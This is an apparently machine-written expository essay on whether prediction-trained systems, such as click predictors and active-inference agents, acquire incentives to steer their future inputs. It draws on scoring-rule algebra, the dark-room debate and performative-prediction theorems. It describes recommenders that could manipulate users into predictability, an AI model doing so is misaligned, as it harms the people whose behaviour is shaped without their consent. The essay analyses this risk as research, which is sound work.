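# Do systems trained only to predict gain an incentive to shape what they later observe?

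## Two ways to lower prediction error

A click predictor is a machine-learning system that estimates how likely a person is to click on an item. Social networks, shops and news apps use these estimates to decide which posts, products or stories to put at the top of the screen. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) described click prediction as central to most online advertising, at a time when Facebook had over 750 million daily users. Engineers train a click predictor by comparing its estimates with what people did and adjusting it to shrink the gap. The prediction error, or loss, is a number that measures this gap.

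Suppose a news app reader clicks on about half of the football stories in the feed, with no detectable pattern. The best possible forecast for each story is a 50% chance of a click, which is barely informative. Now suppose the app, guided by the predictor's estimates, fills the feed with football for some months, and the reader comes to click on nine football stories in ten. The predictor's error on this reader can now drop sharply because the reader has become easier to predict, even though the predictor is no more skilled than before.

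*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) opens with a recommender of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) recounts a similar point the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2019, that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. It could do this without anyone asking it to. The question is whether training on prediction error alone can push a system towards changing what it will later have to predict, and which training methods prevent this.

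### What a prediction score measures

The usual penalty for a probability forecast is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 1 bit whether or not the click comes. A forecast of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits if the click comes and 3.32 bits if it does not. Developers train large language models on the same penalty, called cross-entropy loss, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The main alternative is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0.

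Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who thinks an event has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. This definition assumes that p stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption and examine how doing so affects honest reporting.

A little algebra shows why dropping it matters. Let p be the true probability of a click and q the forecast. The expected log loss is

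L(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Add and subtract p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the expression separates into two parts:

L(p, q) = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. In natural logarithms, this makes −D at most p(q/p − 1) + (1 − p)((1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1), which simplifies to (q − p) + (p − q), or zero. H is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. H does not depend on q, so forecasting skill can reduce D but not H.

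Some numbers, in bits:

| True chance of a click | Forecast | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

A forecaster who says 70% about a 50% event has an expected loss 0.13 bits higher than necessary, and better forecasting can remove only those 0.13 bits. Raising the event's probability from 50% to 90%, and forecasting it accurately, lowers the expected loss by a further 0.53 bits. Even a forecaster who says 70% about a 90% event scores better on average than one who correctly says 50% about a 50% event.

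The quadratic score behaves the same way. Its expected value is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so an honest forecast (q = p) has an expected penalty of 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%.

No strictly proper scoring rule avoids this. Every proper rule splits into a divergence and an entropy, which is the expected loss of a correct forecast. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) states that the entropy of a strictly proper rule is strictly concave. Plotted against p, it curves above the straight line between any two of its points, so at least one end of the interval from 0 to 1 is lower than every point in between. At least one certain outcome therefore has a lower expected loss than every uncertain one. A designer could add a reward or penalty that depends only on the outcome, but the tilted curve would still be strictly concave.

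The lowest expected log loss a predictor can achieve is symmetrical around a click probability of one half, so a user who never clicks is as easy to predict as one who always does. A pure predictor can therefore gain from pushing clicks up or down, whereas a recommender rewarded for the number of clicks gains only from pushing them up.

"The true probability" depends on what the forecaster can observe. Suppose the reader had in fact clicked on 90% of the stories about one club and 10% of the others, with equal numbers of each kind. A predictor that discovered this pattern would cut its average loss from 1 bit to 0.47 without changing the reader. The reduction is the same as before, so the score alone doesn't show whether a system has learned more about its users or changed them. *Solutions to preference manipulation* raises the corresponding practical problem for recommenders that retrain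 repeatedly.

Companies do make some allowance for entropy. Two papers on Meta's systems, *Memento* (2026) on advertising and *SlimPer* (2026) on Instagram's ranking, report "normalized entropy", which is log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average click rate. Suppose a model predicts each user's true chance of clicking. If that chance rose from 50% to 90% for every user, both losses would fall equally and the ratio would stay at 1. But if it rose to 90% for half the users and fell to 10% for the other half, the average would still be 50%, and the ratio would fall to 0.47. Normalizing therefore removes the gain from shifting everyone in the same direction, but not the gain from sorting users into those who usually click and those who rarely do.

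Even small shifts would matter. *SlimPer* treats an improvement of about 0.03% as significant, and moving half the users from 50% to 51% and the rest to 49% would produce roughly that improvement. But both papers compute the measure offline, on recorded data that the model being tested could not have altered.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the field that studies forecasts of this sort, where issuing the forecast changes the distribution of the outcome. They separate the two ways of doing well with an identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a model that might replace it. Then:

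loss of θ once deployed = loss of θ on the data φ produces + (loss of θ on the data θ produces − loss of θ on the data φ produces)

Learning, as they use the term, means lowering the loss on the data φ produces, which is what machine learning ordinarily does. Steering means making the bracket negative, so that θ changes the data into something on which it does better. The equation is a tautology, as they say, but theorists conventionally assumed the bracket was zero and so never had to discuss it.

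Besides reducing entropy, steering can bring the true probability closer to a forecast already made. If a predictor's forecast is stuck at 70%, raising the event's true probability from 50% to 70% lowers the expected loss from 1.13 bits to 0.88. About half of that reduction comes from removing the divergence between the forecast and the true probability, and the rest comes from lower entropy. Forecasts that are accurate once their own effect is counted are called fixed points, and there is a mathematical theory of them.

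### Influence, incentive, learned behaviour and goal

Arguments about this subject often confuse four claims: that a predictor's output affects people, that using this effect would improve the predictor's score, that training has taught it to use the effect, and that affecting people is one of its goals. Each claim requires different evidence.

Influence is the easiest to establish, and it does not always help the predictor. When a traffic service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the forecast fails. Simulations can also show influence, as in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which used data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. Each user's consumption narrowed as the loop of recommendation and response continued. Narrower tastes may well be easier to predict, but we can't tell from the narrowing alone whether any recommender's score helped cause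 it.

Krueger and colleagues give the most useful definitions for incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. Their example is the test set, the data engineers hold back to check a model. Fitting the test set's quirks would raise the model's score, so the incentive is present, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

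Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a stricter account of when a system has an incentive to control something. They draw a causal diagram of the situation and check whether a path runs from the system's decision, through the variable, to the system's score. The system must be able to control the variable and must benefit from controlling it. A chess player would gain from the opponent's immediate resignation but may have no way to bring it about, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A system may also reliably change something that does not affect its score, which Everitt and colleagues call a side effect. The diagrams show where an incentive could exist but do not measure its strength.

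To tell whether a system also has a goal, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask in *Discovering Agents* whether it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. An existing thermostat would not adapt either if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process passes the test because it adapts to consequences, while the frozen system it produces generally does not.

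An example from *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion thread, illustrates the difference. A simple network is trained to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. Training has given it a habit, but not the aim of getting rewarded. In a second case, a recurrent network, which has a memory, is trained on the history of its rewards while the rewarded lever occasionally changes. This network switches levers after a handful of failures, with no further training. The same kind of training can therefore produce either a fixed habit or behavior that tracks the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that the habit is the better general picture of how reward affects a system, though the thread disputes how far that holds.

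A click predictor might therefore steer its readers without having anything we would call a goal, much as a thermostat warms a room. The immediate effect on readers is the same as if it had one. But if someone later blocks its method of steering, a system with a goal may search for another, whereas a system acting from habit will stop having that effect.

### Three conditions

For steering to arise because it lowers prediction error, and not by accident, three things have to be in place.

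The system's output must have some way to affect its later input. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* explains that this requires a person or machine to treat the forecast as credible and act on it, and that the action must affect what was forecast. Sometimes the action affects only the record. If police send extra patrols wherever software forecasts crime, they will record more crime there even if the amount of crime is unchanged. Changing the record is enough, because the predictor's loss depends on it.

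Training must also reward the system for using this channel to influence later data. If a system trains on a fixed archive, its outputs cannot change the next example. When outputs do affect later data, the incentive depends largely on how far ahead training counts those effects. Krueger and colleagues found in simulation that scoring each output only on its immediate result can hide the incentive, but an outer loop that selects among whole trained models can reveal it again.

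Finally, the learner must be able to find the behaviour. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentive analysis predicts what a system will do only if the system is "smart enough". Working out which stories will make an erratic reader more predictable may be too hard, or the learner may reduce its error in easier ways instead. So good behaviour from a weak predictor is poor evidence that a strong one trained in the same way will also behave well.

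Theorems can show that an incentive exists under stated assumptions, as can the older "dark room" argument about agents that minimise surprise. Analysis of learning procedures can show whether training reveals the incentive. Simulations can show a learner acting on it in a world built to allow that. Work on language models can show whether current systems have the abilities needed to act on it, and studies of deployed systems can show that they influence people, but seldom why.

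## The dark room argument about agents that act

A click predictor affects readers only through an app that acts on its estimates. According to one influential theory of the brain, people and animals are predictors too, but they can use their bodies to change what they observe. A person who expects a cup on the table and finds none can remove the error either by no longer expecting it or by fetching one.

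Critics of the theory object that if animals acted only to keep their prediction errors low, they would find a dark, silent room where nothing happens and stay there. Real animals forage, play and explore, so either the theory lacks something or the objection is wrong. The dispute bears on machine predictors because both sides assume a system that can lower its prediction error either by improving its predictions or by changing what it observes.

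### How a predictor comes to act

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain models the causes of its sensory input and works by reducing the model's prediction errors. *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) describes the usual version, in which the model has layers and each layer predicts the activity of the one below. When a prediction fails, the error passes upwards and the higher layer revises its prediction. A clang from behind a door marked "KITCHEN" sounds like pots and pans because the higher layers already expect them there. The brain also estimates how reliable each error signal is. This estimate, called the signal's precision, determines how much the error changes the model, so a glimpse through fog changes it less than a clear view does.

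Action uses the same mechanism. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The prediction is false at first, but the brain keeps it by giving the resulting error very low precision. Reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match. On this account, a walk to the cafeteria is a long series of predicted sights, sounds and movements that the walker makes come true.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a mathematical theory of this kind, active inference, in which perception and action both serve to reduce surprise relative to the agent's model of the world. The surprise of an observation o is the model's log loss on it, −log P(o). This differs from astonishment. An elephant on stage at a magic show astonishes the audience, even though a magic show is a fairly likely place to see one.

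An agent can seldom calculate its surprise exactly, because it would have to consider every possible hidden cause of what it observes. Active inference agents therefore minimise a substitute, the variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. In the notation of the previous section, the relation that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* comes to:

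F = −log P(o) + D(Q(x), P(x | o))

Here x is the hidden cause, Q(x) is what the agent currently believes about it, and P(x | o) is what it should believe by Bayes' theorem. Perception lowers F by improving Q, which shrinks the divergence D, but it cannot change the first term because the observation has already happened. Action can lower the first term by bringing about observations that the model finds more probable. Friston's free energy principle extends this to all living things, which in his view persist because they keep F low.

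### The exchange of 2012

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation. Thornton plays an information theorist, Friston a physicist and Clark a philosopher.

Thornton presents the objection as a dilemma about where the agent's expectations come from. If the agent has no real model of the world, only the frequencies of its raw sensory data, its best policy is to block its senses altogether, or to go to the nearest dark room and never move. If the agent may have any model at all, going to a dark room is no longer best for every agent, but almost any behaviour will reduce surprise relative to some model, so the claim that animals reduce surprise becomes true by definition.

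Friston answers by distinguishing two entropies. H(s) is the entropy of the sensory signals s taken alone, and a dark room makes it low. The agent instead minimises H(s | m), the average surprise of those signals to an agent with model m. A dark room has low H(s | m) only for an animal whose evolution or development has prepared it to expect darkness, such as one that lives in caves. An animal that expects a rich, changing environment will find the dark room surprising and leave. Friston admits that this is circular and compares it to natural selection, where animals survive because they are fit and we call them fit because they survive.

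To show how much this allows, Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all reduce surprise but calculate it differently. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first calculates surprise from the way light falls on solid objects, finds pink unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second uses the overall statistics of the image, finds blobs normal, and does nothing. The third expects neighbouring pixels to differ, so it wanders off and ends up in a back room in front of a tartan flag. The fourth concludes that a pink elephant is standing on the pitch, and flees.

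Friston replies that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or the robots' designer would select it. Clark doubts this, because someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to take the average. Many animals also share a wood, each adapted in its own way, so it is unclear what it could mean for one of them to be optimal.

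### Two rooms

For example, suppose an agent can choose between a dark room, where it always observes darkness, and a lit room, where it sees one of four colours, each with probability 1/4. The entropy of its observations is 0 bits in the dark room and 2 bits in the lit room, so an agent that minimises entropy stays in the dark room, as the critics claim.

Now give the agent a prior P*, the probability that its model assigns in advance to each observation. If a room produces observations with distribution Q, the agent's average surprise there is:

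average surprise = H(Q) + D(Q, P*)

This is the earlier split of log loss into entropy and divergence, except that the forecast P* now stays fixed and the agent chooses the distribution Q. Active inference theorists call the divergence *risk*.

Let the prior give darkness a probability of 1/16 and each colour 15/64. Then:

risk in the dark room = log₂(1 ÷ 1/16) = 4 bits

risk in the lit room = log₂(1/4 ÷ 15/64) = log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.09 bits

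The lit room has a much lower risk. Its average surprise is also lower, at 2.09 bits against 4 for the dark room, although its entropy is higher. But if we leave the rooms unchanged and reverse the prior, so that darkness has probability 15/16 and each colour 1/64, the risk is 0.09 bits in the dark and 4 in the light, and the agent stays in the dark. So minimising surprise does not by itself lead an agent into the dark room, as Friston argues, or out of it, as Thornton argues.

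The example also exposes a weakness in Friston's appeal to selection among models. An agent that is certain of darkness and sits in the dark has an average surprise of zero. The best possible model for the lit room gives each colour a probability of 1/4, and its average surprise is still 2 bits. If we compare pairs of room and model by average surprise, the dark room again scores better. Evolution seldom produces an agent that stays there because it would starve. Friston accounts for starvation by assigning a high average surprise to an animal that keeps its sensory entropy low only briefly. That may be reasonable for animals, but it means that the danger of dying keeps them out of the dark, and a machine predictor that needs no food would not face this danger.

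### Hunger, optimism and pessimism

Most people first reply that anyone in a dark room will eventually get hungry. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* gives the standard version of this reply. The brain minimises error on average and in the long run, and we do not expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely for long. Worried relatives and landlords will also come to the door.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the argument by pointing out that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there and perfectly predicting the course of his hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The two sides are using "expect" in different senses. Hunger is nearly certain as a forecast for someone who stays in a room without food, but severe hunger is rare over an animal's whole life. The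 defence depends on the second sense, and on the animal continuing to expect not to be severely hungry as evidence to the contrary accumulates.

Sun and Firestone doubt that predicting we will leave dark rooms can explain why we leave them. A thirsty person who predicts a drink can make the prediction true by finding water, or can stop predicting the drink, which is often easier. Treating some predictions, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", as immune to revision would not solve this, because people go without water when they are fasting for religious reasons or know the supply is unsafe. A theorist could add these exceptions to the prediction one by one, but it would then only describe what people do, not explain it. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves without any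 reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Sun and Firestone think that "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will" is likewise either false or compatible with anything.

If prediction alone drives action, the theory also has to explain why people pursue good things they have little reason to expect. *The Problems with Prediction* cites a question from the psychologists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw about whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be such an unusual state for her.

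Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that the brain's predictions have an optimistic bias. The body keeps predicting adequate glucose during a famine, and the resulting error drives the animal to forage. Whether an agent acts on a prediction or gives it up depends on precision. A hunger striker temporarily gives social or ideological expectations more precision than signals from the stomach. A child who believes she is brilliant at maths and finds that she isn't may lower her expectations, turning a goal into an ordinary belief. On this account, goals and beliefs are the same kind of state and differ only in how readily they change in response to evidence.

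In a second article, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply with a "Homeostatic Room". It has an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, so the predictions about glucose and temperature all come true, but people would still want to leave. Defenders of the theory can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but a day of solitary meditation is an optimistic prediction for an ascetic and a bleak one for someone else. Which predictions count as optimistic therefore depends on what a person wants, and the theory was supposed to avoid relying on wants.

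They then turn to predictions that people hope will fail, and this seems to me the most damaging part of their case.

People plainly do not act to fulfil whatever they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on an evening out might take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions caused the actions that fulfil them, this person would drink more because of the prediction, and the friends, who now expect it too, would encourage the drinking. A voter who expected a candidate to lose would likewise start canvassing for the opponent.

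Precision may be part of the answer. Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that precise predictions about one's own bodily movements lead to action, and a forecast about an election contains no such predictions. This explains the drinker less well, because drinking consists of bodily movements. And if precision separates the predictions people act on from those they merely hold, it plays the role of desire in ordinary psychology. The theory can then account for pessimism only by bringing back the distinction between belief and desire that it was meant to remove.

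Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, sides with Sun and Firestone and adds a problem about speed. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the higher layers will need many guesses to arrive at the elephant. If the signal carries enough detail to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent the picture. Klein grants that error signals work well in motor control and early vision, but he wants evidence of a mechanism before extending them to motivation. This is a serious objection to a theory of brains, but an engineer could still build a machine that picks its actions by their predicted surprise, so the question of that machine's incentives remains open.

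### Where the curiosity comes from

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, also defend the theory. They argue that leaving the room raises prediction error for a while, but exploring teaches the agent to predict better, so an agent that minimises error over a long enough period will be curious. Sun and Firestone object that nobody has said how long the period is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. People also reread familiar poems and take last trips when they are dying, and neither is likely to improve their later predictions much.

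An agent that minimises entropy already has 0 bits of it in the dark room and expects 0 bits in the future, so learning cannot reduce it further. Exploration helps only if the agent's prior makes something outside the room worth finding, or if the agent is rewarded for gaining information for its own sake.

Active inference agents do get this credit, because they choose their plans by a different quantity, the expected free energy. For a single future step, theorists write it in two ways:

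G = risk + ambiguity

G = average surprise − information gain

Risk is the divergence D(Q, P*) between the observations the agent expects from a plan and those that are probable under its prior. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state of the world. A broken gauge has high ambiguity. In the second line, average surprise measures how improbable the expected observations are under the prior, so it is low when a plan leads to preferred observations. Information gain is the average divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state after the observation and its beliefs before it.

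The two lines agree when the agent updates its beliefs exactly. Average surprise is entropy plus risk, and information gain is entropy minus ambiguity, so subtracting information gain from average surprise cancels the entropy and leaves risk plus ambiguity. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) mostly defines risk over hidden states, not observations, and adds two terms that give credit for learning how states produce observations and how actions change states.

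Consider two versions of the lit room. In the first, one of four coloured lamps is on, and the agent learns which by looking. In the second, a single faulty lamp flickers at random between the four colours, so there is nothing hidden to learn. With the original prior of 1/16 for darkness, the values in bits are:

| | Dark room | Four lamps | Flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
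| Risk | 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average surprise | 4 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 4 | 0.09 | 2.09 |

The agent prefers the four lamps to the flickering one only because it can learn something from them. If the same lamp stays on, a second look provides no new information and the expected free energy rises to 2.09 bits. Only the prior then keeps the agent out of the dark room. If the prior is reversed, the agent chooses the dark room, because its expected free energy is 0.09 bits, while that of the four lamps is 4 bits even after the information gain is subtracted.

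Seth and colleagues write that the credit for curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics of minimising surprise. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which three of the four (Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz) also wrote, argues that the credit is added. The paper extends free energy directly to future observations, requiring that the result still compare the agent's beliefs with its model and still be an upper bound on surprise. The quantity that meets both requirements, called the free energy of the future, penalises information gain. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives the expected free energy, so the credit for curiosity is, in the paper's words, "present by construction".

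In the example, the agent's beliefs are exact, so the penalty cancels against another term and the free energy of the future equals the average surprise, which is 2.09 bits for both versions of the lit room. An agent that minimised this quantity would leave the dark room because of its prior, but it would have no reason to prefer lamps it could learn from.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement that they think is better justified. It measures the divergence between the whole future the agent predicts and the whole future it desires, including hidden states. The credit for information then follows from the derivation. When the agent's beliefs are exact, this divergence equals the risk alone, so the flickering lamp scores as well as the four lamps. They acknowledge that the measure generally adds a push towards states whose observations the agent cannot predict.

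These choices can decide which room the agent enters. With a prior of 1/3 for darkness and 1/6 for each colour, average surprise is 1.58 bits in the dark and 2.58 in the light, so an agent that minimises surprise stays in the dark. Risk is 1.58 bits in the dark and 0.58 in the light, so an agent that minimises risk leaves. An agent that minimises expected free energy leaves for the four lamps but not for the flickering one. Seth and colleagues are right that exploring can reduce surprise later. But a preference for information that does not depend on any later benefit comes from the choice of objective, which "minimise surprise" leaves open.

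Torresan and colleagues saw a version of the same effect in simulation. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Some agents had a preferred square for each step, while others had only a preference about where to end up. The agents with only a final preference often gave a low risk score to plans that failed, because they had seldom tried those plans and were unsure where they led. An uncertain prediction can be closer to the preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square. If the preference puts 92% probability on the goal and 1% on each other square, a prediction spread evenly over all nine squares has a risk of 2.75 bits, while a prediction that is certain of one wrong square has a risk of 6.64 bits. The researchers describe this as an implicit drive to try unfamiliar actions.

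### Preferences written as predictions

The behaviour described so far depends mostly on the agent's prior. Torresan and colleagues note that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they ought to prefer, so a designer has to specify the prior in advance. This choice made a large difference in their experiment. When the prior placed nearly all its weight on one square at each step, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final preference took longer to learn, and their success rate dropped sharply at around the fiftieth episode before recovering.

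They conclude that choosing the prior amounts to designing a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. If each state's prior probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, then its surprise, measured in natural logarithms, equals minus the reward plus a constant. Minimising average surprise is then the same as maximising average reward. The formula fits an agent that prefers dark rooms as well as one that prefers crowds, which is Thornton's complaint.

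Seth and colleagues defend the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, some of which researchers can test, for example by predicting eye movements. Van de Cruys and colleagues defend it by arguing that once we specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, all its behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. Sun and Firestone accept that a framework need not be falsifiable, but they note that the claim to cover the whole mind can be false.

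The two-room example supports a middle position. If we fix the agent's prior before watching it, the theory predicts that the agent will leave if the prior puts 1/16 on darkness and stay if it puts 15/16 there. But if we infer the prior from the fact that the agent left, we haven't explained why it left. The theory has content to the extent that biologists or designers can establish the prior independently of the behavior they want to explain.

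The agent's choice also depends on whether its prior can change. Suppose the agent treats its prior as a record of 16 past observations, one of which was dark, and updates the record by counting. After three more dark observations, the probability of darkness is 4/19, slightly more than that of any single colour, and staying has lower average surprise than leaving. After fifteen, the probability is 16/31, and staying also has lower risk. An agent that keeps its forecasts accurate by learning from what it sees can therefore come to favour staying in the dark room. A fixed prior prevents this, but the agent's model then remains wrong for as long as the agent is in the dark.

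Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, investigated the problem with a simulated active inference agent. They trace the paradox to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. Their earlier paper, *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), described a simulated agent that could find its way towards light even though its simple model bore little resemblance to its surroundings. They also describe a case in which the agent's behaviour became "pathological". A prediction in an agent like this works much like a thermostat's set temperature. It is inaccurate until the agent acts to make it true, and its usefulness depends on what the agent does in response.

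Both sides in the dark room debate accept that an active inference agent shapes its own observations. It selects actions by scoring the observations it expects from them, so in the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is present and the agent pursues it by design. The two sides disagree about which observations the agent will seek, which depends on its prior and the exact quantity it minimises. A machine predictor that continually fits its model to its data has no fixed prior that would make it leave a dark room. If it could choose its inputs, as reinforcement learners trained to minimise surprise can, predictable ones would improve its score. Most predictors choose no actions, and their incentive depends on whether training gives any credit for the influence of their outputs on later observations.

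## Theorems on forecasts that change their own outcomes

Most predictors can shape what they observe only through people who act on their forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it predicted.

### Accurate public forecasts

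Two papers from 1954 gave a more hopeful answer. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, contrasted private forecasts, which change nothing, with public ones, and asked when a public forecast could still come true. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast can help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect).

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that an underdog effect lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point for each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 60%, the candidate gets 57.5% and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 58% instead, the candidate gets 58% and the forecast is correct.

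Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's general argument with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The response function R gives the outcome R(x) that follows a forecast x. Its curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous, the curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one forecast satisfies R(x) = x. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives the same result for several quantities at once.

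The argument shows that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Small errors can also have large effects. Rothschild extended their work in 1964 using a standard model of farm prices, in which the price settled down if the public forecast was perfect but never did if it was slightly wrong.

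Without continuity, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose an event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and does not happen otherwise. Every forecast is then badly wrong. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can still be right on average. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50%. The event would happen half the time, and a check too coarse to tell the two forecasts apart would find no error.

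Perdomo's method does not require the forecaster to know how people respond. It takes an existing algorithm that keeps its forecasts accurate on average even when an adversary picks the outcomes, and converts it into a single randomised predictor. The predictor's error on a chosen set of checks shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

So Morgenstern was wrong to think that publishing a forecast must spoil it. In the election example, an accurate forecast is the best possible one because it fixes the result exactly, with no error. In most cases, an accurate forecast still leaves some entropy, which the forecaster may be able to reduce by steering the outcome.

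### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. They describe a model's influence with a distribution map, D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on D(θ).

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces itself. If the data do not depend on the model, the two definitions are equivalent.

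Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. The coin carries a visible mark, x, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. With the quadratic score, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For a natural bias of 0.2 and an influence of 0.25, a coin marked +1 gives these values:

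| | Forecast of heads | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal model | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecast is ten percentage points too high. This adds 0.01 to its expected error, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by 0.019.

Ordinary retraining converges to the stable model. Suppose a developer starts with a forecast of 50%, observes many tosses, fits a new model to them, deploys it and repeats the process. The forecasts for a coin marked +1 go from 50% to 70%, 75%, 76.25% and 76.56%, and each round removes three quarters of the remaining gap to the stable model's forecast.

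Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way under three assumptions:

- Changing the parameters by one unit changes the data distribution by at most ε. They measure this by the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.
- The slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, changes by at most β when the data change by one unit.
- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least γ.

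If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. For a convex loss with curvature γ, this moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the models converge to a single stable point wherever they start.

Retraining can fail if any of these assumptions is false. For the event that happens only when the forecast is below 50%, retraining produces forecasts that alternate forever between 1 and 0. A loss without curvature can also cause alternation, however weak the influence is. Suppose the loss is θ times the outcome, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome is εθ. The only stable point is θ = 0. If θ starts even slightly above zero, the outcome is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1 to minimize the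 loss. The outcome is then negative, so retraining moves θ to 1, and θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1.

The stable and optimal models are close together when influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. A predictor with little influence therefore has little to gain from steering outcomes.

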